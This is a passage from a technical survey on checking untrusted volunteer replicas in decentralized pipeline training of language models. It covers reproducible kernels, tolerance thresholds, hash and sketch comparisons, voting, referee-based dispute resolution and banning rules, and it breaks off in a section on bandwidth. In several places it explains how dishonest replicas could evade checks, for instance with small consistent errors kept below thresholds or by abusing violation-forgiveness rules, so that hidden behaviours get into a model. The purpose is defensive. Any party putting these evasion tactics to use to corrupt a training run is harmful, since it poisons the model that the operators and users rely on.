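| RepOps, in Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times the training time of PyTorch |
| CertiSum, in Rhyner and colleagues | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | 11.8–60.5% more time per step on larger inputs |
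| Megatron Core's deterministic mode, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Repeated runs of one configuration | 2% more time |
| *EigenAI* | One class of GPU | 2–5% of matrix-multiplication speed |
| Batch-invariant kernels, as reported in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* | One model of GPU, any batch size | About 20% of matrix-multiplication speed |

The last two rows cover only matrix multiplication, and a complete system can slow down more. Rhyner and colleagues list the batch-invariant kernels at 1.6 to 2.1 times the normal running time. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a server's throughput fell by 56% when just one request in the batch needed batch-invariant kernels, because the whole batch then had to use these slower kernels.

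A pipeline can avoid part of this overhead because its micro-batches can all have the same size. *CoRun* (2026) observes that most optimized kernels return the same result for a token at any position in the batch, as long as the batch shape stays the same. An operator could therefore require replicas to process micro-batches one at a time, or in fixed-size groups with padding in the empty places. The replicas would still need to avoid kernels that add results in the order they arrive.

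With any exact method, replicas have to use the slower, reproducible kernels for all their work, even if the trainer compares only a small share of it, because a replica should not learn in advance which outputs the trainer will compare.

### Comparing only like hardware

The second remedy allows different machines to disagree and compares outputs only from machines that should agree. *BOINC* (2019), the paper on the volunteer-computing platform of that name, calls this homogeneous redundancy. The server sorts computers into classes whose members compute identical results. Once it has sent a job to one computer, it sends further copies only to computers in the same class. BOINC can sort computers coarsely, by operating system and processor vendor, or more finely, by processor model as well. Projects can also define their own classes, and can require every copy of a job to run on the same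 version of the program.

In one BOINC project, Windows computers returned slightly different results from other machines, so correct results from the two groups failed validation when compared with each other. valterc (2014), in *Validation problems (update)*, reports that the project fixed this by treating the groups as separate classes, which let it compare results bit for bit within each class.

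For pipeline training, replicas in the same class would have to share a GPU model, driver and library versions, and the settings that choose kernels. Homogeneous redundancy adds no arithmetic, but it divides the replica pool. If the eight replicas in the running example's pool are drawn at random from four equally common GPU models, a given replica has a 13% chance ($0.75^7$) of having no partner with the same model. With ten equally common models, the chance rises to 48%. The operator could reduce this risk by placing new volunteers in pools that already contain their GPU model, but SWARM's rebalancing moves replicas between stages without regard to GPU model.

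Small classes cause other problems too. A volunteer's post in the forum thread *@Markku* (2004) describes one at Predictor, an early volunteer project. Machines running one version of Linux began to fail every job within seconds. The server had already marked those jobs as Linux work, so it could not give them to computers with other operating systems, and volunteers using those computers eventually ran out of work. In a pipeline, a fault shared by one GPU model could also make two honest replicas agree on a wrong output. An attacker who brings several machines of a rare model would often have them compared with each other.

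### Reproducing one GPU's arithmetic on another machine

*Hawkeye* shows how to check a GPU's work without a second GPU of the same model. Badash and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores add and round, and wrote a program that repeats those steps on an ordinary processor. The checker only needs to know which GPU did the original work, and the GPU can run its normal kernels at full speed.

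They recovered the arithmetic by feeding the hardware chosen numbers. To find its internal precision, for example, they made it add 1, −1 and a tiny number $2^{-c}$, then increased $c$ until the tiny number no longer appeared in the result. On Ampere GPUs, they found that it appeared down to $2^{-24}$. Other tests showed which products the hardware adds together and whether it rounds or cuts off surplus bits. The finished simulators matched the hardware on all 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices, across three GPU generations and several number formats.

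The simulation took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. A standard transformer layer of that width does the equivalent of about twelve such products for one sample of 4,096 tokens, so simulating its forward pass would take around ten minutes. This might be acceptable for settling an occasional dispute, but it is far too slow for routine comparison.

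*Hawkeye* also does not yet cover a whole stage. Badash and colleagues leave attention, other complex operations and GPUs from other vendors to future work. In one of their examples, the same short product gave 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, even though they found that the two GPUs' Tensor Cores follow the same structure. The difference may come from the kernels, whose behaviour a checker would also have to reproduce.

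In an earlier method by Srivastava and colleagues, which *Verde* summarizes, the original machine computes in 64-bit precision, rounds each result to 32 bits, and records which way it rounded in cases where another machine might round differently. The checker uses these records to round the same way. With this method, training GPT-2 took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the version with 1.5 billion parameters produced 18 megabytes of records per step. The method works only if differences between machines stay within the extra bits, which *Verde* points out is not guaranteed.

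### Allowing a tolerance

The third remedy is to accept two outputs if they are close enough. Volunteer projects have long done this. *SETI@home* (2025), on the search for radio signals from other civilizations, reports that two computers' results had to agree within 0.1 hertz in frequency and 1% in power.

*BOINC* warns that a tolerance suits only numerically stable calculations, in which small differences stay small. In an unstable one, such as many physical simulations, two correct results can differ widely. This favours comparing a pipeline one stage at a time from the same input, because rounding differences then grow through only a few layers instead of building up over a long training sequence.

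A common measure for two tables $h$ and $h'$ is the relative distance

$$d = \frac{\lVert h - h' \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another is cosine similarity, which IOTA, a network for pipeline training, uses in its checks:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert h' \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the tables point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores magnitude, so a replica that halves all its activation gradients still scores 1, while every earlier stage receives only half the training signal. A check that uses cosine similarity should also compare magnitudes.

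Either measure can also miss a concentrated error when applied to a whole table. Suppose a sample has 4,096 tokens whose rows have about the same norm. A replica could reverse the sign of 20 rows, and its table would still have a cosine similarity of 0.990 with the correct table. Comparing the tables token by token and judging the output by its worst row is safer.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should come from measurements on honest machines. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran each operation of several neural networks on four GPU models, from the consumer RTX 4090 to the H100, and set its thresholds from the distribution of differences between the results. For transformers, these thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than limits derived from worst-case rounding error.

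They then designed attacks that altered the numbers as much as the check would allow. With the measured tolerances, no attack succeeded and no honest result failed, even when they tripled the tolerances. With the worst-case limits alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter language model succeeded. These tests covered inference with fixed weights and 32-bit arithmetic.

To do the same for a pipeline, an operator would run the same micro-batches on trusted machines covering every common GPU model, using the number formats and compression of the real run. If the replicas' weights drift apart in normal operation, the honest pairs must include this drift, and the threshold has to be looser. The operator should repeat the measurements during training because the size and spread of activations change.

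The false-alarm rate must be very low because each update involves thousands of comparisons. If the running example compares every output at its 14 exposed stages, in both passes, it makes 28 comparisons per micro-batch and 3,584 per update of 128 micro-batches. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would then produce three or four false alarms per update between honest replicas. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 updates requires a rate of about three in a million. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes about a million honest comparisons without an alarm. An operator who can't collect that many has to add a safety margin, as Yao and colleagues did when they tried tolerances three times looser.

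A looser threshold misses more tampering, but how much this matters depends on the attack. A table of zeros has a relative distance of 1 from an honest one, and a table with its signs reversed has a distance of 2. Any sensible threshold catches both. A replica that saves work by computing in lower precision is harder to catch, because its errors resemble ordinary rounding. If the threshold must also allow for drift in the weights, such a replica may pass every time.

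An attacker can also add a small error that stays below the threshold and always points in the same direction. If honest replicas' rounding errors are independent, averaging over 100 micro-batches shrinks them to about a tenth of their original size but does not shrink the attacker's error. Yao and colleagues found in tests that many small permitted errors did not naturally add up within a model, but in their setting an error affects only the model's answer. In training, the error changes the weights, and the attacker can add it again in the next update.

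An operator could look for a consistent error by averaging the signed differences between one replica and its partners over many comparisons. An average that does not shrink as comparisons accumulate suggests such an error. The replica may still be honest, because the Tensor Cores that Badash and colleagues tested always cut off surplus bits, which pushes results slightly towards zero. The operator would therefore first have to learn the normal average for each pair of GPU models.

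### Comparing hashes or whole tables

Exact arithmetic greatly reduces the data needed for a comparison, because the second replica can send a hash of its output instead of the output itself. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a table of any size into 32 bytes. In Snewin's example, this replaces 67 megabytes per sample. The trainer should compute the first replica's hash itself, from the table it passes on. Otherwise the replica could send a false table with the hash of the correct one. The trainer must also keep the first hash secret until the second replica has answered, or the second could copy it without doing the work. *Verde*'s procedure for settling disputes also relies on hashes, so it needs exact arithmetic.

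Hashes cannot be compared with a tolerance, because changing one bit of a table gives a completely different hash. Rounding the numbers coarsely before hashing does not solve this because, as with 8-bit compression, all 17 million numbers would have to round the same way on both machines. Even if the rounding step were 17 million times larger than the difference between honest machines' outputs, about one number per table would be expected to round differently. With steps that coarse, most tampering would not change the hash.

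The trainer therefore needs both tables or a sketch of each, a shorter summary that approximately preserves distances. One way to make a sketch is to multiply every number in the table by a random sign, +1 or −1, and add up the results. The squared difference between the two replicas' sums equals, on average, the squared distance between their tables. Repeating this with 100 sets of random signs usually gives the distance to within about 15%. A sketch of the whole table then takes 400 bytes. Сreating a separate sketch for each of 4,096 tokens takes 1.6 megabytes but is better at finding concentrated errors.

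The trainer should choose the signs only after receiving the first replica's table. If the replica knew them earlier, it could send a false table with the same sums as the correct one.

An operator can also combine the two methods. Replicas with the same GPU model and reproducible kernels can send hashes, while replicas with different GPU models send sketches that must match within a tolerance.

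## Deciding which output is right and repairing the run

A mismatch between two replicas shows that at least one of them returned a wrong table, but not which one. The trainer has to find out which before it can safely send a table to the next stage. If a wrong table has already been sent on, the operator also has to undo the damage and decide whether the replica responsible may keep working.

### How many copies a decision needs

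Suppose at most $f$ of the replicas running a stage are faulty, whether by accident or on purpose. With $f+1$ replicas, at least one output is correct, so if all the outputs match, they are all correct. If they differ, the trainer has detected a fault but can't yet tell which outputs are wrong.

If at most $f$ replicas are faulty, asking $2f+1$ of them is enough to identify the correct output. At least $f+1$ will be honest and return matching outputs, while the faulty ones can return at most $f$ copies of any false output. In the running example, where two of the eight replicas in each pool are dishonest, three replicas are enough to detect any false output and five are enough to correct it.

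Research on fault tolerance often gives a higher number, $3f+1$. It comes from the problem of Byzantine agreement, in which machines must reach a common decision even though some may send different messages to different recipients. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that without signed messages, agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the participants are honest.

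Suppose there are three machines, and A has to tell B and C which input to process. B receives $x$ from A, but C reports that A sent it $y$. B can't tell whether A sent two different inputs or C is misreporting, because it sees the same messages in both cases. Since A may be honest, B has to process $x$. If C is honest and did receive $y$, it has to process $y$ for the same reason. A dishonest A can therefore make two honest machines process different inputs.

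A trusted trainer removes this problem. It sends every replica the same input and collects the outputs, so the replicas never have to agree with each other. A run without a trusted trainer could use a committee instead. In *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, Yin, Martin and colleagues split a replicated service into machines that agree on the order of requests and machines that execute them. Agreement still needs $3f+1$ machines, but execution needs only $2f+1$. In a pipeline, the committee would handle agreement and would not need GPUs, so tolerating one faulty replica would take three GPU computations instead of four.

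The right value of $f$ also depends on what kind of fault the operator expects. In *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant MapReduce*, Costa, Pasin and colleagues protected a system for processing large data sets against accidental hardware errors. They defined $f$ as the largest number of faulty copies that return the same wrong result, and expected $f=1$ to be realistic. That is reasonable for accidents, since two failing GPUs are very unlikely to corrupt a table of 17 million numbers in the same way. Colluding replicas can easily return the same wrong table, so against them $f$ has to count every dishonest replica the trainer might ask.

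### Voting with a quorum

Volunteer-computing projects settle mismatches by collecting results until a required number of them, called a quorum, match. *BOINC* sends each job to two unrelated computers and, if the results differ, sends more copies until it has a quorum or reaches a copy limit. Einstein@Home, a BOINC project that looks for pulsars, required three matching results in its first year and two since, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). The matching results must come from computers with different owners, so one volunteer with two machines cannot validate their own work.

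With a quorum of two, the server accepts a false result as soon as two computers return it, no matter how many honest computers it hasn't asked. Raising the quorum to $f+1$ prevents this if at most $f$ computers can return the same false result.

A pipeline has less time and fewer computers for this procedure than a volunteer project. Einstein@Home typically gives a computer two weeks to return a result and can choose from a large population of computers. A trainer has only the few replicas in one pool, and the micro-batch cannot move on until the vote is over.

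When the comparison allows a tolerance, output A may match B, and B may match C, even though A and C do not match. If the trainer counted this as three votes for one answer, an attacker could submit a false table at the edge of the tolerance and have it counted with honest ones. A stricter rule accepts a group only if every pair in it matches. The trainer should then forward one of the returned tables rather than their average, which would include part of any small false shift.

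### Asking for more copies only when needed

A fixed vote often wastes work. If the trainer asks five replicas and the first three outputs match, the other two can't change the result. Brun, Edwards and colleagues, in *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation*, compared three procedures:

- Traditional redundancy asks a fixed odd number $k$ of machines and accepts the majority answer.
- Progressive redundancy starts with only $(k+1)/2$ machines, the smallest possible majority. If they disagree, it asks as many more as it would take to complete a majority, and repeats this until one answer has $(k+1)/2$ votes.
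- Iterative redundancy keeps asking until one answer is ahead of the other by a chosen number of votes, $d$.

The third procedure follows from a result about how much a vote proves. Suppose each machine is right with probability $r$, independently of the others, and all wrong machines return the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If $a$ machines return one answer and $b$ return the other, the probability that the $a$ machines are right is

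$$\frac{r^a(1-r)^b}{r^a(1-r)^b+(1-r)^a r^b}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^{a-b}}.$$

The final expression depends only on the lead $a-b$, so a vote of 106 to 100 is as strong as a vote of 6 to 0.

A small example shows what each procedure costs. Let $r$ be 0.75, with every replica an independent draw from a large population. A fixed vote among five replicas is right with probability 0.896. Progressive redundancy gives the same answers but starts with three replicas. The three disagree with probability 0.5625, which requires a fourth, and the first four split two against two with probability 0.211, which requires a fifth. The average number of copies is

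$$3+0.5625+0.211\approx 3.77.$$

Iterative redundancy with $d=2$ starts with two replicas. They agree with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$. If they disagree, the lead is zero and the procedure starts over with two more, so it takes $1/0.625=1.6$ rounds on average, or 3.2 replicas. The accepted answer is right with probability $0.75^2/0.625=0.9$, slightly better than the fixed vote. The table adds an example from Brun and colleagues with less reliable machines and a higher target.

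| Procedure | Copies for about 90% reliability, $r=0.75$ | Copies for about 97% reliability, $r=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 5 | 19 |
| Progressive | 3.8 | 14.2 |
| Iterative | 3.2 | 9.4 |

Brun and colleagues also tested the procedures on BOINC with 200 machines around the world, making the machines return a wrong result 30% of the time. Iterative redundancy again reached a given reliability with the fewest copies. It is slower, because the server has to receive one round of answers before it can determine whether to send out another. In simulations, a task took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long as under a fixed vote.

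They count it as an advantage that the operator only has to choose $d$, without knowing $r$, but the reliability that a given $d$ provides still depends on $r$. A lead of two gives 90% confidence when three quarters of the machines are honest, and only 60% when 55% are. If most of the machines are dishonest and return the same false answer, a larger lead makes that answer more likely to win.

A pipeline also needs much higher reliability than these examples because each micro-batch depends on many votes. The running example has 28, two at each of the 14 exposed stages. If each vote is right 90% of the time, all 28 are right only 5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, iterative redundancy would need a lead of eight and an average of 16 copies to get 99% of micro-batches through without a wrong decision. That is twice as many replicas as the pool contains.

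The trainer needs far fewer copies when there is a reliable limit on the number of dishonest replicas in the pool. If no more than two of the eight are dishonest, any three matching outputs must be correct. A trainer that asks three replicas, then adds others one at a time until three outputs match, needs 3.9 copies on average when the dishonest replicas always return the same false output, and three when they behave honestly. The number of copies therefore depends heavily on how confident the operator is about who is in each pool, and it falls as the trainer identifies and removes dishonest replicas.

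### Repeated gradient computation in data parallelism

Machine-learning researchers first used these ideas in data parallelism, where a central server collects the weight gradients. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides the machines into groups and gives every machine in a group the same training samples. The server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the winning gradients. Each group needs $2s+1$ members to tolerate any $s$ dishonest machines, because all $s$ might be in the same group.

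Chen and colleagues proved that no scheme can recover the exact sum of gradients with less repetition than this. The repetition makes the trained model identical to the one a run without attackers would produce. Outlier tests cannot guarantee this because they also discard some information from honest volunteers.

The repetition adds a lot of computation and slows training. Tolerating five attackers among 45 machines requires computing each gradient eleven times. In a test with ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, computing the gradients took 20.8 seconds per iteration, compared with 1.6 seconds in ordinary training. A full iteration, including communication and voting, took about 68 seconds instead of 30. With the geometric median, a robust form of averaging that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, it took about 254 seconds, most of it spent computing the median on the server.

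*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduced the repetition by allowing attackers to win some of the votes. It places machines in small random groups, takes a majority vote in each, and then applies an outlier-resistant average to the winning gradients. If a quarter of a large population is dishonest, attackers have a majority in about 16% of groups of three and 7% of groups of seven. The averaging step therefore receives far fewer false gradients than it would without the votes. On image-recognition tasks under strong attacks, adding the votes raised accuracy by almost 40% compared with outlier-resistant averaging alone.

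*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) instead adds copies only after a mismatch. The server gives each sample to $f+1$ machines and accepts the gradient if all the copies match. If they differ, it sends the sample to another $f$ machines, takes a majority vote, and permanently removes the machines that were outvoted. Each such vote removes at least one of the $f$ dishonest machines, so the server needs the extra copies in at most $f$ iterations. Over a long run, it therefore averages close to $f+1$ copies per sample or fewer, compared with $2f+1$ in DRACO.

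Their second scheme makes these checks only in randomly chosen iterations. If it checks with probability $q$, the share of computed gradients that the server uses for training is on average at least

$$1-q\,\frac{2f}{2f+1}.$$

With $f=2$ and a check in one iteration out of ten, this is 92%. False gradients can enter the model in the other iterations, but a machine that keeps sending them will eventually do so in a checked iteration.

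### What carries over to a pipeline

The counts of $f+1$ and $2f+1$ apply to stage outputs as well as gradients, and so does the practice of requesting more copies only after a mismatch. Removing identified replicas also has the same benefit as it does with gradients. The running example has 28 dishonest replicas at its exposed stages, so 28 votes that detect a false output are enough to remove them all, provided that each of these votes leads to a removal and the removed machines do not return.

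The second step in *DETOX* does not work for pipeline stages. A server can tolerate a few false gradients because it averages them with many correct ones. A stage's output goes to the next stage and is never averaged with others, so every vote has to be right.

The two settings also differ when a vote has no winner. In *DETOX*, the server uses a gradient of zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update. But in a pipeline, sending zeros as activations would ruin the rest of the computation, as it did in the experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues. A trainer without a winning output has to rerun the micro-batch or drop it.

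DRACO's guarantee of an identical model doesn't fully carry over to a pipeline either. DRACO votes on the weight gradients, which update the model, but pipeline votes on activations and activation gradients leave the weight gradients unchecked. The guarantee also requires honest copies to match exactly, so it doesn't hold when outputs are compared with a tolerance.

### Settling a dispute with a referee

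A majority vote counts answers without checking any of them. If two parties disagree about a long calculation, a third can instead find the first line where they differ and work out that line. This method is called refereed delegation. In *Verde*, two machines run the same training program, and a referee with little computing power decides between them:

1. Each machine sends the referee a hash of its final checkpoint, the saved state of the model. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
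2. If they differ, each machine sends hashes of checkpoints from throughout the run. The referee finds the last pair that match and the first pair that differ.
3. The machines rerun the part between those two checkpoints and save more closely spaced ones. They repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement down to a single training step.
4. Each machine lists the operations in that step, such as matrix products, in a fixed order. For each operation it sends a hash of a record, which names the operation and contains hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee checks this list against the machine's earlier checkpoint hash, so neither machine can change its account during the dispute.
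5. The referee finds the first operation whose records differ and asks both machines for the full records.

The machines' records can differ in their operations, inputs or outputs. If they list different operations or connect them differently, the referee checks which version matches the model. If they list different inputs, the referee traces where the input came from. An input taken from the starting weights must match the checkpoint hash that both machines accepted, and an input produced by an earlier operation must match the output that both recorded for that operation. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operation to see which machine's hash is right.

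The narrowing down costs the two machines little. If they save 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the program.

One honest machine is enough for the referee to reach the correct result, however many dishonest ones oppose it. If there are more than two different results, the referee can settle the disputes in pairs, and the honest result always wins. If every machine is dishonest, the referee can still expose all but one of them, but it accepts the last one's false result. If they all return the same false result, the referee has no dispute to settle.

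Refereeing and voting on demand take the same amount of work as long as the outputs match, because both need $f+1$ copies to be sure of including an honest one. After a mismatch, voting needs up to $f$ further runs of the whole stage, while a referee needs two lists of hashes and one operation. Refereeing also works when most of a pool is dishonest. If seven of eight replicas return the same false table and the eighth returns the correct one, a referee rejects the false table, which a vote would accept.

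A pipeline would need only part of Verde's procedure. When a trainer has sent two replicas the same input, it can already identify the disputed micro-batch and stage, so the replicas can go straight to comparing operations. The trainer would need a hash of the stage's weights from before the dispute, such as one that all replicas confirmed after the last all-reduce. Without it, a dishonest replica could run every operation correctly on weights of its own choosing.

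The referee must also be able to reproduce the disputed operation bit for bit. *Verde* uses RepOps for this. If both replicas use the same NVIDIA GPU model with reproducible kernels, the simulator that Badash and colleagues built could instead check a disputed matrix product. *Verde* leaves models divided among several machines to future work, so its tests do not show how well the procedure would work in a pipeline.

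The operator could also keep one trusted GPU machine that downloads the weights of a disputed stage and reruns it. This method needs no list of operations and still works when outputs only have to match within a tolerance. It is too slow if disputes are frequent, but each resolved dispute exposes at least one dishonest replica, so disputes should become rare if the operator can keep exposed replicas out.

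A fast test of correctness would remove the need for both votes and referees. In *Supervised Distributed Computing*, Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues (2026) assume that workers can verify an output much faster than they can compute it. Under this assumption, their scheduling method succeeds with any fixed share of dishonest workers below 100%, and on average little more than one honest worker has to compute each task. Such tests exist for matrix products, which make up most of a stage's arithmetic. But a stage passes on only its final table, so a replica would also have to send the matrix products computed inside the stage, and the other operations would need their own tests.

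### Repairing the micro-batch and the update

Repair is simplest when the trainer waits for the comparison before sending anything on, because a false output then never reaches the next stage. If a vote or referee has identified the correct table, the trainer forwards it. Otherwise, the trainer can send the input to other replicas, as SWARM trainers already do when a replica fails to respond.

If the pool has no more replicas to query, the trainer can discard the micro-batch. In the running example, this loses one of the 128 micro-batches in an update. Discarding it during the forward pass requires no cleanup, because no replica has computed a weight gradient from it. If the vote fails during the backward pass, the later stages have already added the micro-batch's weight gradients to their running totals. Those gradients are still usable if every earlier comparison was right, but the later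 stages then use one more micro-batch in the update than the other stages do. Each pool therefore has to divide its total by the number of samples it used.

Other systems continue processing a micro-batch without a correct output. Lu and colleagues' system skips the suspect stages. When Dolatabadi and colleagues' system detects a false output, its verifiers send a stored average of past activation gradients during the backward pass. This lets training continue without revealing the detection to the attacker. But the stored average does not depend on the text in the micro-batch, so it is better to use the correct gradients when another replica can supply them.

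Waiting for every comparison slows the pipeline. Costa and colleagues planned to avoid a similar wait by starting the next step on the first copy of a result and restarting it if later copies disagreed. A trainer could likewise forward the first replica's table at once and compare it with the second replica's when that arrives. The replicas would then have to delay each weight update until all its comparisons were complete.

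A late mismatch is harder to repair because the false table has already affected the loss, and through it the weight gradients at every stage. Each replica on the route has added its gradient to a running total. Subtracting that gradient requires either saving a copy, which takes a lot of memory, or computing it again. A simpler remedy is to leave those replicas' totals out of the all-reduce. With 128 micro-batches spread evenly over eight replicas, each total covers 16 micro-batches, so this loses an eighth of the update at every stage.

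In any case, the operator should leave out a replica's total if a vote or referee has found that replica dishonest. Its other outputs may have been correct, but comparing outputs does not check its weight gradients.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Once replicas have applied a false update, rerunning the micro-batch no longer helps, and the only complete repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the fault. Every stage has to return to the same checkpoint, because stages that kept their newer weights would no longer fit the restored ones. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 100 updates and finds each fault immediately, the run loses 50 updates on average each time it returns to a checkpoint.

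Slow detection makes this worse, because newer checkpoints may already contain the damage. In the main tests of Dolatabadi and colleagues, most attacks on activations led to a ban after six or seven iterations. An attack on activation gradients that used noise imitating honest values lasted 230 iterations on average before a ban. An operator who kept only the latest checkpoint during that attack would probably have saved corrupted weights, so keeping several is safer.

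Returning to an earlier point in the run may not be worthwhile after a brief or weak attack. Gupta and Vaidya treat correction as optional, arguing that training converges from any starting point and will recover once the dishonest machines are gone. Results from Dolatabadi and colleagues give this some support. Attackers who reversed 30% of the signs in their activations stayed in the run for 71 iterations on average, but the final loss was 3.84, compared with 3.82 without an attack.

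Both points concern how well the model fits its training text, but a hidden behaviour may survive further training without raising the loss. A normal loss curve is therefore not enough reason to keep weights that a known attacker has influenced. The argument for keeping them is also weaker near the end of a run, when few updates remain to correct the damage.

### Suspending and banning replicas

How quickly to ban a replica depends on what a mismatch proves. With exact arithmetic and a referee, one false output proves a fault, though the cause may be failing memory rather than fraud. If outputs are compared within a tolerance, an honest replica can occasionally exceed it. With only two copies, even a large mismatch does not show which replica is at fault.

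The trainer could ban both replicas after a mismatch without asking a third. If each mismatch in the running example removes one honest and one dishonest replica, the pool ends up with four honest replicas and no dishonest ones. However, the bans remove half the pool, including two honest volunteers.

A milder sanction is to treat a replica as untrusted until it has returned a number of valid results. *SETI@home* did this after a mismatch or an impossible value, and checked all the computer's work against other computers in the meantime. *BOINC* grants credit, the points that volunteers collect, only for validated results. A pipeline that pays its volunteers could likewise withhold payment for disputed work. This would remove the reward for skipping the computation but would not deter someone who wants to damage the model.

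Dolatabadi and colleagues ban a replica immediately if its deviation is more than 100 times the threshold. A smaller violation adds one to the replica's violation count, and they ban the replica when the count reaches five. The count falls by one after 100 consecutive steps without a violation.

This protects honest replicas only if false alarms are already rare. Suppose the running example uses full duplication and one in a thousand comparisons raises a false alarm. If each false alarm counts against one of the 112 exposed replicas, an honest replica receives a violation about every 31 updates. It would rarely go 100 updates without one, and would usually be removed after about 160 updates. At three false alarms per million comparisons, violations average about 10,000 updates apart, and the count almost always returns to zero before the next one.

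An attacker can also exploit the forgiveness rule. A replica that sends one moderately false output and then behaves honestly for 100 steps returns to a count of zero, and it can repeat this indefinitely. If all 28 dishonest replicas in the example did this at different times, more than a quarter of updates would contain a false output. Mismatches decided by a referee's ruling or a certain majority should therefore count permanently, and only those that rounding could explain should be forgiven.

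False accusations were common in some tests of SENTINEL, which has no duplicate outputs to compare. In tests on one dataset, three of every eight replicas were dishonest and used a mixture of attacks, and about one in six of the replicas SENTINEL flagged was honest. When attackers sent old activations in a model of 1.2 billion parameters, more than 60% of the flagged replicas were honest. Banning an honest replica also helps the attacker by raising the dishonest share of the pool. In the running example, one such ban raises that share from 25% to 29%.

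When a trusted trainer compares the outputs, it is harder to falsely accuse someone on purpose. A replica can cause a mismatch only by returning a different table, and the false table loses the vote if the trainer then consults enough honest replicas. To shift the blame, the attacker needs accomplices in the same vote. Accomplices do not help when a referee decides, because the referee can reproduce only the honest replica's operation.

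Banning replicas for dishonesty also requires changes to SWARM, whose existing ban usually ends within minutes. The new ban has to last longer and apply at every stage, since SWARM can move a replica to another pool. Trainers also have to share their violation counts. With 32 trainers counting separately and a limit of five, a replica could commit four violations with each, 128 in all, before any trainer banned it.

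## Counting the cost in compute, bandwidth and waiting

A replica that repeats another replica's work could be processing new text instead. How much the repetition slows training depends on what limits the run, because a second copy adds little delay if it uses a GPU or a connection that would otherwise be idle.

### Compute

The unit of compute here is the arithmetic of one forward pass through a stage. Computing the activation gradients and the weight gradients takes about one unit each, so training on a micro-batch takes about three units, or four if the replica repeats its forward pass before the backward pass.

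If $k$ replicas each do all of this work, throughput falls to $1/k$ of what the same machines could achieve without checks. Two copies halve throughput, and the five copies needed to correct any false output in the running example reduce it to a fifth.

Duplicating only the forward pass adds one unit:

$$\frac{1}{3} \approx 33\% \ \text{(stored activations)}, \qquad \frac{1}{4} = 25\% \ \text{(repeated forward pass)}.$$

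Throughput then falls to 75% or 80%, but the activation gradients go unchecked. The second replica can check those too without computing weight gradients, which it would discard anyway. If it checks each pass as the micro-batch arrives and stores nothing between passes, it runs the forward pass twice and computes the activation gradients once, which takes three units.

The trainer can save one of these units by waiting until the activation gradients $g_s$ come back from the later stages. It then sends $h_{s-1}$ and $g_s$ together to the second replica, which runs its forward pass once and returns both outputs. The micro-batch has to continue unchecked until the replica responds. The request also looks different from ordinary work, so a dishonest replica can recognize it as a check and answer it honestly.

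| What the second replica repeats | Extra compute if replicas store activations | Extra compute if they repeat the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 33% | 25% |
| Activations and activation gradients, in two requests | 67% | 75% |
| Activations and activation gradients, in one later request | 67% | 50% |
| Everything, including weight gradients | 100% | 100% |

The figures in the two middle rows are slightly too low for a transformer, because its attention layers multiply activations by each other, and that part of the backward pass has no weight gradients to skip.

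Reproducible kernels slow down all the work, including micro-batches that nobody checks. If they make it $r$ times slower, and each of $m$ extra copies adds a share $c$ from the table, the GPU time per micro-batch grows by a factor of

$$r\,(1 + mc).$$

The 67% slowdown that *Verde* measured on an A100, combined with one complete extra copy, multiplies GPU time by $1.67 \times 2 = 3.34$ and leaves 30% of the original throughput. Running three copies with ordinary kernels and comparing their outputs within a tolerance leaves 33%.

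The measured overhead can be lower than these counts if GPUs sit idle between tasks. In Bamboo, where each machine repeats the next stage's forward pass, the extra work lengthened BERT training by 20%. Thorpe and colleagues found that about 7 percentage points of this came from preparing for failures, so the repeated pass added about 13 percentage points. In their eight-stage pipeline, the first four machines were idle long enough to run the whole repeated pass, and the last four were idle long enough to run about 60% of it. SWARM fills much of this idle time with other micro-batches, so its overhead may not be reduced as much.

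### Memory

A second replica in the same pool needs only working memory for one more micro-batch. In Lu and colleagues' scheme, a neighbouring stage needs a second set of weights, plus a second set of update statistics if it updates its copy independently.

*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), a paper on recovering lost stages, puts the size of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with its update statistics at roughly 700 gigabytes, or ten bytes per weight. At that rate, a stage with a billion weights takes up 10 gigabytes. A machine that also held its neighbour's layers would need 20 gigabytes, most of the memory on a 24-gigabyte consumer card.

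Larger stages leave no room for a neighbour's layers. Orion-100B ran on 48 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and an average stage had about 6 billion weights, which would take up around 60 gigabytes at the same rate. To make room, the operator would have to divide the model into more, smaller stages, which adds network transfers for every micro-batch. Thorpe and colleagues recommend pipelines with 1.5 times as many machines for this reason.

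Blagoev and colleagues warn that redundant computation by a neighbour can be too demanding for large models because every machine must run an extra forward pass. They also list memory and communication overheads that grow with the size of the model, even when no machine fails.

### Bandwidth

Let $A$ be the size of one table of activations or activation gradients. In SWARM, as Dolatabadi and colleagues describe it, a replica downloads three tables for each micro-batch. It downloads its input in the forward pass, then downloads that input again, along with the activation gradients, in the backward pass. It uploads two tables, one in each pass.

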